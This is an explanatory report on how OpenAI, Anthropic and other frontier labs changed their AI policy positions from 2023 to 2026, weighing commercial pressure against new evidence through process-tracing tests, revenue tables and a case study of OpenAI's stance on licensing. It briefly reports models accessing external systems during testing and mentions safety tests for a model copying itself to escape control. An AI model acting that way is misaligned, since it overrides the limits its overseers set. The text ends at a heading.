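# How frontier AI labs changed their policy positions as commercial pressure grew, 2023 to 2026

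## What counts as a change of position, and how to test its cause

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The labs that matter most to American AI policy are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also earn money from older businesses such as advertising and software; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. All of them tell governments which rules they want, and several changed what they asked for between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI proposed government licensing of AI models in 2023, sought protection from state laws in 2025 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Journalists reported the last step as a reversal, as in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

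Critics often attribute labs' changes of position to commercial pressure, meaning the influence of revenue targets, investors, spending commitments and rivals on a lab's decisions. The labs more often cite what they have learned about AI. Choosing between these explanations first requires knowing whether the position changed at all, which depends on some terms that news reports tend not to distinguish.

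Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain models. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before the public can use it, and the tester may have no power to stop the release. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) described OpenAI's request as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which sounds close to licensing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked for common testing, independent assessment, and shared rules on when development should slow or stop, but he named no public body that could block a release.

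Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported preemption of state laws on frontier safety "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". It wanted that framework to require evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Without such a framework, preemption would leave no rules on the subject. Export controls limit the sale of goods abroad, and in AI they mainly apply to advanced chips.

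### Where the labs state their positions

A stated policy position is what a lab publicly asks of governments or promises about its own conduct. Letters on a particular bill give the most specific positions because they address a fixed text. In testimony, legislators can press a witness on details the company would have left out. Consultation responses answer a government's request for views. When a US agency makes a rule, it publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone and must consider them before it decides (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Agencies also ask for comments on broader plans before they have proposed a rule. Official posts and policy agendas cover more topics and bind the company less. One of the principles in OpenAI's June agenda is being prepared to update its positions as it learns more.

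Promises about a lab's own conduct are easier to track. Anthropic keeps a public page of dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Several come with a redline, a copy that marks changes from the previous version, so outsiders can compare the wording.

### Four things that get called a reversal

Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, separates the goals of a policy from the instruments that serve them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the elderly, the pension is an instrument and the amount it pays is a setting. Governments often adjust settings, occasionally change instruments, and rarely overhaul all three. The distinction is also useful for sorting changes in the positions of companies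 that lobby governments.

A lab changes its goal when it seeks a different outcome, for instance when a company that sought binding limits on its industry starts to seek freedom from them. It changes its means when it seeks the same outcome by a different route. OpenAI presents its support for state laws as a change of means. It wants a national standard, but until Congress passes one, it encourages states to pass matching laws that Congress could later adopt. It calls this approach "reverse federalism".

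Changes of means are hard to tell from changes of goal, because almost any reversal can pass for a change of means if someone describes the goal vaguely enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. This was a change of means if the goal was to keep catastrophic risk low, since pausing was one of several ways to do that, but it was a change of goal for anyone who valued the policy because it could stop a company. The fairest procedure is to take the goal from the narrowest wording the lab used before the change.

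A company's stance on a bill can change because the bill was amended, even if the company's underlying position stayed the same. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it did not support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "in its current form", and proposed amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was about halfway between its own version and the original, and that the benefits now likely outweighed the costs. This can fairly be described as a move from opposition to qualified support, but Anthropic could have written both letters while applying the same standard to each version of the bill.

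The fourth case is a new emphasis for a new audience. Lehane (2025) opened OpenAI's response to a Trump administration consultation by quoting the president's executive order on American "global dominance" in AI. That same week, Axios (2025) observed that the leading companies' message had shifted from calling for regulation and warning of dangers to promoting growth and beating China. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by seven AI executives for adherence to the doctrine in its title and found that the scores of five rose over time. It cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in 2020 of frameworks that consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability, and in 2025 of policy that addresses risks "without stymying innovation".

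Wording also differs between audiences in the same period. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found "ethics" or a related word in 3.8% of 424 articles on OpenAI's website and in 17.2% of 180 research publications. The word "policy" surged in OpenAI's texts in 2017 and 2018, but mostly in its machine learning sense of the rule by which a program picks its next action. A change in vocabulary is a reason to check whether a company has changed what it asks for, but it should be called a reversal only if that has changed too.

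### Why the explanations overlap

A real change of position has four possible explanations. The lab may have changed its mind because of new evidence about what AI can do or the harm it might cause. Its finances or its competitors may have changed. Politics may have changed, through an election or a shift in what governments want to hear. Or the lab may have learned which rules work, by operating under them or watching others do so. Hall's definition of policy learning covers both past experience and new information, but for AI labs it helps to separate them, because a company can learn that a rule is unworkable without learning anything new about AI.

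Labs often give several of these reasons at once. When Anthropic (2026) announced its February 2026 rewrite, it cited more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The news site Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Firstpost also reported that Anthropic noted in the new policy that governments had turned towards competitiveness. Companies can also combine politics and competition in a single argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes company submissions that tied relief from regulation at home to rivalry with China.

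The causes are also hard to separate because they often occur together. A more capable model attracts customers and investors, which raises revenue and the stakes of falling behind. The same model may behave alarmingly in tests, and once the public hears of it, legislators respond. OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory national safety rules came about a week after it released a new flagship model. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that the call followed incidents in which several developers' models had accessed external systems during testing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The events of that month can therefore be used to support any of the explanations.

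Another weakness of commercial pressure as an explanation is that it can push a lab either way. A lab about to sell shares might want fewer rules so that it can release products faster, or it might want more, to reassure investors or to replace many state laws with one national law. Unless those offering the explanation say beforehand which way the pressure should push, no position the lab takes could count against it.

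### Five tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If evidence changed a lab's mind, the change should have come fairly soon after the evidence appeared. The chronology should also include funding rounds, rivals' releases, elections and the progress of the bill in question. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) shows why the bill's progress matters. As Congress moved towards creating Medicare in 1965, business groups that opposed this public health insurance programme for older people began to speak in favour of helping them with medical costs. Broockman concluded from private papers, committee minutes and recorded telephone calls that the groups were backing a smaller scheme because they expected to lose. OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills on 9 September 2026, after all four had passed the legislature, fits this pattern. But Governor Newsom could still have vetoed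 them, as he had vetoed SB 1047 two years before, so the endorsements could have made a difference.

A lab's stated reason should be specific enough for an outsider to check. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the four bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities", and he cited research in which AI agents did some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. An outsider can check that claim, but Lehane did not say which bills he meant or how the jump related to each. The connection is plain for a bill on screening orders for synthetic genes, which could help someone make a biological weapon, and less so for one that registers AI auditors. But thin support is weak evidence of bad faith, because it is common in business submissions. Among 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules, Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied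 less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length.

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to testing explanations of single historical cases, notes that testimony establishes that a source made a statement, but not that the statement is true. A lab worried about safety would cite safety, but so might a lab worried about its share price, so a general appeal to safety is weak evidence of which concern motivated the lab. A detailed reason that could embarrass the company if it proved false is stronger evidence.

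Comparing labs that have the same evidence but different interests can help test why a position changed. In August 2024, Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Anthropic judged that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs, that Google and Meta had expressed concerns, and that OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government. All four could read the same bill and published research, so public evidence alone does not explain why they disagreed. This doesn't show that money was the cause, because each lab also sees private test results on its own models, and people can weigh the same risk differently in good faith. When labs with different interests change position in the same direction, shared evidence becomes a more plausible cause, but so does a political change that affected them all.

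It also matters how much a lab gives up by taking the new position. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. A public promise constrains a company because breaking it would be embarrassing. Other commitments cost money upfront, which the company can sometimes recover later, or in instalments. A lab that asks for testing it already performs gives up little, and a rule that a large company can easily afford may ruin a small rival. OpenAI's September proposal deserves some credit on that last point, because Lehane wanted the requirements to fall on a handful of well-resourced labs and to spare startups and researchers far from the frontier.

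Finally, a lab's lobbying and spending should match its public position. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasted OpenAI's praise for state action with its president's funding of a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums) that was trying to preempt state AI laws. But an executive's donations are not necessarily the company's. OpenAI also openly favours preemption under the right federal law, so whether its position and the funding conflict depends on what kind of preemption the group wants. Campaign money is also an imperfect guide to beliefs. Broockman notes that political action committees give more to whichever party holds the majority, most likely to gain access to its members.

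### A worked example, with invented numbers

These tests rarely all point the same way, and probability gives a method for combining them. Fairfield and Charman use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new information, in the form of odds:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under explanation A ÷ its probability under explanation B)*

Suppose a lab drops its opposition to a safety bill. It could have done so because of circumstances (finances, competition or politics) or because of evidence (it learned something new about AI or about which rules work). All numbers in this example are invented. If we have no reason to favour either explanation, the odds start at 1:1.

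The lab made its announcement a month before selling shares to the public. Suppose the probability of that timing is 0.8 if circumstances drove the change and 0.4 if evidence did. The ratio is 2, so odds that started at 1:1 become 2:1 for circumstances, a probability of 67%. The lab also published results that bear directly on the bill, from tests that outsiders can repeat. Suppose the probability of that is 0.2 if circumstances drove the change and 0.6 if evidence did. The ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 2:3 and the probability that circumstances drove the change falls to 40%.

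How far an observation shifts the odds depends only on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other. If the share sale had been equally likely under both, the odds would have stayed at 1:1, however suspicious the sale looked. The result is also weak by the standard of Fairfield and Charman, who measure the weight of evidence in decibels and suggest about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, for evidence that decisively favours one explanation. The two observations together come to less than 2 decibels in favour of evidence as the cause.

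The calculation goes wrong if someone counts the same fact twice. For example, a newspaper might report that the lab's bankers were preparing the share sale. Counting this as a new observation, with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, would double the odds from 2:3 to 4:3 and make circumstances the more likely explanation, at 57%. But anyone who already knows about the sale would expect such a report under either explanation, so its ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely move. Observations about AI labs overlap in this way because one capability jump can produce the revenue, the alarming test results and the hearings in Congress. Fairfield and Charman recommend judging each new observation in light of those already counted, though they admit that this can be extremely hard.

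Mixed motives are even harder to test. Fairfield and Charman would list the mixtures as separate explanations, from "predominantly" one motive through "both in relatively equal measure" to "predominantly" the other, and the researcher must then decide how "predominantly" differs from "mostly". Inside a company, the safety staff may support a decision for one reason and the finance department for another, and the public letter may not show which group prevailed. Political scientists have questioned whether the method is worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends it. Fairfield and Charman concede that any numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. They think people who start from different odds may still agree on which way a piece of evidence should move them, even though they don't expect the method to produce a precise probability.

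## The labs' revenue, spending and competition, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2bn a year and Anthropic's at about $100m. By the autumn of 2026 the rates were roughly $50bn and $68bn. Both companies had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need. Whether commercial pressure can explain a lab's change of position depends partly on how much strain the lab was under at the time.

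Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a company's revenue for a recent period, sometimes a single month, scaled up to a year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate exceeds its actual revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9bn to $10bn, but its revenue for the year was nearly $4.6bn, as Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, citing Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its run rate, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

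Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published the company's run rates for 2023 to 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given Anthropic's. The companies announced most of their valuations, but the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's 2023 valuation, Reuters reported its $500bn valuation of October 2025, and CNBC reported Anthropic's 2024 valuation. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's compute commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600bn of compute spending by 2030.

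Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported third-quarter 2026 revenue of $10bn for OpenAI and $16.96bn for Anthropic. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI excludes its partners' share of some sales. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's last private valuation was $965bn, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and its IPO valued it at about $1.5tn, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). Tully (2026) totalled the company's compute contracts in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

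| OpenAI | Run rate | Valuation | Main new investors | Compute commitments or plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2bn | about $29bn, January | Microsoft | not disclosed |
| 2024 | $6bn | $157bn, October | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | not disclosed |
| 2025 | over $20bn | $300bn, March; $500bn, October | SoftBank | about $1.4tn over eight years, November |
| 2026 | about $50bn, November, Forlini | $1.25tn sought, November, The Straits Times | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | about $600bn by 2030, February |

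| Anthropic | Run rate | Valuation | Main new investors | Compute commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.1bn | not disclosed | Google, Amazon | not disclosed |
| 2024 | about $1bn | $18.4bn | Amazon, Menlo Ventures | not disclosed |
| 2025 | $9bn to $10bn | $61.5bn, March; $183bn, September | Iconiq, Microsoft, Nvidia | includes $30bn with Microsoft, November |
| 2026 | about $68bn, four times third-quarter revenue, Dina | $380bn, February; $965bn, May, Inquisitr; $1.49tn, November, Dina | public shareholders, strategic partners | $630bn, October, Tully |

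### Spending that a lab cannot take back

Anthropic cannot cancel about $441bn, or 70%, of the $630bn that Tully counted. That amount equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Reuters found a lower total, $518bn over a decade, in the September draft, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800bn after Anthropic made its preliminary prospectus public in October. Some of the contracts set minimum payments. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, for example, it must pay the difference.

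Contracts like these give a lab a reason to oppose rules that delay a release, because the capacity costs the same whether or not a new model is on sale. Spread evenly over ten years, $441bn comes to about $3.7bn a month. A month's delay would cost much less than that, since older models keep selling, but customers do respond to new ones. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat between the end of September and the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations, and Forlini reports that this was at least partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Fixed costs also make foreign customers more valuable, because each additional market helps pay for chips and training that the lab must buy anyway. Both companies have also taken money from Gulf investors, which gives them a further interest in where American chips may be exported.

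OpenAI needs investors to keep funding its losses, while Anthropic needs customers to keep buying for long enough to cover its contracts. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter, more than its revenue. It expects to burn $45bn of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130bn on its balance sheet, enough for just under three years at that pace. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567m. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7bn, but $72.4bn of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and its operations brought in $3.9bn of cash (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

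These dates narrow the possible explanations for particular decisions. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, before its sales stalled, so the slowdown can't have prompted the call unless executives saw it coming. By September, though, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on quarterly revenue, and OpenAI was preparing a share sale, which it has since put off until 2027. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and raised $30bn. It was still losing money then, even on its own adjusted measure, with a margin of minus 13% in the first quarter, but the margin rose to plus 19% in the second.

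### Investors who are also suppliers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it added a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. Later investors wanted the cap removed. Those who put in $6.6bn in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank could halve the $40bn round it led in 2025 if OpenAI had not done so by the end of that year. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board and received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services.

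The restructuring gave OpenAI a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Delaware and California. Their attorneys general could have gone to court to block the restructuring, and they obtained conditions on safety oversight before letting it proceed. OpenAI's fundraising therefore depended partly on state officials for most of 2025, the same year it asked the federal government for protection from state AI laws.

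Anthropic's backers are mostly companies that sell it computing power. Amazon invested $8bn in 2023 and 2024, and Google invested $2bn in 2023 and more later. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn and Nvidia up to $10bn, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30bn of computing power from Microsoft. These investors have little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The partners' leverage comes from their business with Anthropic, nearly half of whose revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell competing models.

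Anthropic's record gives only weak support to the idea that a company adopts its investors' policy positions. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support while Google, already a large shareholder, was raising concerns about the bill. Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic even though Nvidia wants to sell chips to more countries and Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls. Anthropic's investors may still have led it to soften some positions in private.

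### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and made it public on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the offering raised $81bn. Strategic partners were to buy another $26bn of shares privately at the same price. The $1.49tn valuation was something of a disappointment because investors had expected $2tn over the summer, but by 4 December the shares were trading 45% higher.

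US law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the risks that could materially hurt it. Anthropic's IPO filing describes them in about 94 pages. Anthropic wrote that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It warned that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in decisions about government contracts and staff visas. It also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of Commerce Department export controls, the White House's framework for checking models before release, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on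 AI policy.

Anthropic had already lost business because of one of these risks. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Anthropic would probably have settled the dispute if it had been following short-term revenue alone.

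Risk factors are a poor guide to what a company wants from government, though. Lawyers list any risk whose omission might support a shareholder's claim that the company hid something, but they have no similar reason to list the ways a rule might help. The prospectus also describes commercial pressure towards caution. Many employees joined Anthropic for its safety mission, and the company warned that morale could fall and staff could leave if they come to feel it is not living up to those values. Enforcing its own rules also costs Anthropic revenue. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

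### Competition from China and from richer companies

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6m in computing, not counting research, failed experiments or the purchase of chips. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600bn of market value in a day. Altman said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, and in its March 2025 response to the Trump administration the company cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

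R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, which makes the labs' statements that spring hard to explain. The labs may have been responding to new evidence of how cheaply others could catch up, to the threat R1 posed to prices, to a new government receptive to arguments about beating China, or to some combination of these.

Leading models were getting closer in performance before then. On a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Chinese labs kept releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Such a model can hold down prices without being the best, because any cloud company can offer it without paying the developer for each use. OpenAI also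 faced competition from American rivals. Its recovery in the third quarter of 2026 came partly from what The Straits Times called aggressive price cuts, and by December it was competing with a well-received Google model and Amazon's first open model.

Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100bn in 2024 and Meta about $62bn, mostly from advertising, so neither had to persuade investors to cover an AI lab's losses. Google still plans to raise $80bn for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But a slow year in AI does not threaten either company's survival, so if they took the same position as OpenAI, OpenAI's need for cash would be a weak explanation for it. xAI now earns money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic. It is part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised at least $75bn from a share sale in June 2026.

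### Why a large lab may want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The simplest way to gain is through fixed costs, which are easier for large companies to bear. In a hypothetical example, a safety law that cost every developer $50m a year in testing, audits and reports would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab with $50bn and half from a start-up with $100m. The large lab might complain about the paperwork, but it would end up with fewer competitors.

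This argument is weaker when a law exempts small developers, as OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would. A big lab could still gain from regulation in other ways. Following one national law costs less than following many state laws. A testing requirement adds little cost for a lab that already tests, but more for a rival that doesn't. Rules can also reassure business customers and insurers, which matters to a company that has told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

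A lab may also want to be careful but fear losing customers to less careful rivals, and a rule that binds every lab removes that fear. Mowshowitz sees this concern in Anthropic's prospectus, which he reads as saying that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A sincere lab would take this position if slowing down alone achieved nothing, but the position also suits a lab that would rather not slow down.

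The effect of commercial pressure on a lab's position should therefore depend on the rule. A lab with large fixed commitments should resist open-ended delays to releases and limits on foreign sales. It should be more willing to accept disclosure, testing it already does, and a single national standard, especially when rivals must comply too. A lab that asks for a regulator with power to block its next model, or for export limits that close off its own markets, contradicts this prediction.

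## OpenAI on government licensing of AI models, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licences. On 8 May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". Altman was answering different questions at the two hearings, and he had said in 2023 that he was not proposing licences for the models that existed then, but critics often cite the two statements as proof of a reversal.

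### What Altman asked for in 2023

Altman brought up licensing in his opening statement, before any senator asked about it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing. He suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for the development and release of models "above a threshold of capabilities". He described his plan most fully when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. An agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether each model met the standards.

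The licence would have covered building a model as well as releasing it. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that losing a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology. Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that works at a human level in many fields, and said reaching that point might take a long time. For existing models he supported lighter measures, including published test results, independent audits and labels on AI-generated images.

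Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about AI far more capable than AGI. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much the capabilities of the best models grow each year. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licences or audits, which the founders called burdensome. They thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption by implication covered everything OpenAI was then selling. This fits poorly with Altman's testimony, in which he had called independent audits of existing models very important.

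Quartz pointed out that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold. Without a number, nobody could tell how much OpenAI was offering to give up. A threshold just above GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could have covered the company's next release, while one set at superintelligence might not have covered any model for ten years.

The exemption for small developers is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted licences to keep competitors out. So is Altman's request, reported by GeekWire, that oversight focus on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. However, a licence could still have slowed a wealthy rival that was trying to catch up.

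### What OpenAI told European officials

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which put its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes.

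OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It wanted to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and it sought exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It also gave the makers of "foundation models", a category that OpenAI supported, a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected to making them a legal minimum.

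These documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the article's headline suggests. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. A spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had requested the paper and that the Act had changed substantially since. OpenAI was also arguing about systems that, as Altman later told senators, did not need a licence. Perrigo reported no private opposition to licensing more powerful systems.

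Still, OpenAI was more willing to accept strict rules for models it had not yet built than for those it was selling. It tried to narrow binding rules on its existing products. A Commission source said that staff at the June 2022 meeting never explained what good regulation would look like. In May 2023, the month of his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later said the company had no plans to leave.

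### Microsoft, Google and IBM

Other companies were divided on licensing in 2023. In its May paper *Governing AI*, Microsoft supported a new agency to license highly capable foundation models and the data centres that run them. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred to leave AI to the regulators that already oversee each industry, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

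This pattern fits commercial interest fairly well. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested $13bn in OpenAI, had the leading model and favoured licences, while Google was trying to catch up and did not favour them. However, sincere disagreement could also produce this pattern, because a company that expects very powerful AI soon has more reason to want a special agency for it. The companies largely agreed in Brussels, where the rules would have covered products already on sale. Microsoft and Google both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose models, and OpenAI argued much the same.

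### The 2025 exchange

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators at the 8 May 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race", as largely friendly and deferential. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that the two remarks journalists quoted most were replies to separate questions from the chairman, Ted Cruz. Cruz first asked whether America or China was winning, and how America could stay ahead. Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time" and listed what would preserve it, including infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

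Cruz then said that technical standards were often a code word for regulation. He criticised European rules and SB 1047, which he said would have created a "California DMV" for AI models, a reference to the state office that registers cars. He asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

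Cruz was not describing Altman's 2023 plan or any bill then before Congress. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said right afterwards that he didn't think anyone, even on his own side, was proposing European-style approval. Few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had already called heavy-handed. Altman's explanation covered rules on training data, the difficulty of building infrastructure and chips in America, and the danger of setting standards too early. It had little to do with approving dangerous models.

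His other answers are better evidence that his position had changed. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said it wasn't needed but could be helpful. He supported outside testing, which OpenAI already used, but he was answering a question about voluntary tests.

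Altman also asked for "an approach like the internet", which he credited with helping the country to flourish. In 2023 Senator Richard Durbin had said he was unhappy with the results of leaving online platforms alone, and Altman had replied, "Me, either." He kept part of that view in 2025, agreeing that the internet era had done a poor job of protecting children, but he now presented light regulation of the internet as a model for AI.

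Altman's prepared remarks offer the clearest comparison because no senator's question shaped them. In 2023 he used his opening statement to propose licensing. In his later written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he promoted OpenAI's data centres and described its own safety testing. He no longer asked for an agency that could refuse to license a model, and he proposed no compulsory tests, audits or other binding checks on OpenAI's most powerful models.

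### Was licensing only for later systems?

OpenAI can reply that Altman never wanted licences for models like those on sale in 2025. His answer to Hirono and the superintelligence post both support this. Even his most sweeping statement in 2023 may have been narrower than it sounds. When Graham asked whether the tools OpenAI was creating should need licences, Altman said yes, but Graham cut him off as he began to add something. Supporting a licence for a few extraordinary systems is consistent with opposing mandatory approval for every new version of ChatGPT.

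This reply explains why Altman opposed licences for existing products, but not why he stopped asking for an agency to oversee future systems, which he believed were getting close. In 2023 he said AGI might take a long time, but in his written testimony two years later he was confident that it would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Congress would have to create the agency, which would then have to hire experts and develop tests. That could take years, so by his own forecast 2025 was a good time to start.

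Altman could have told Cruz that a broad approval requirement would be harmful but that the most dangerous systems needed a licence. Cruz was short of time, but Altman had another chance to say this when Schatz asked about self-regulation.

### What developers had learned about risk

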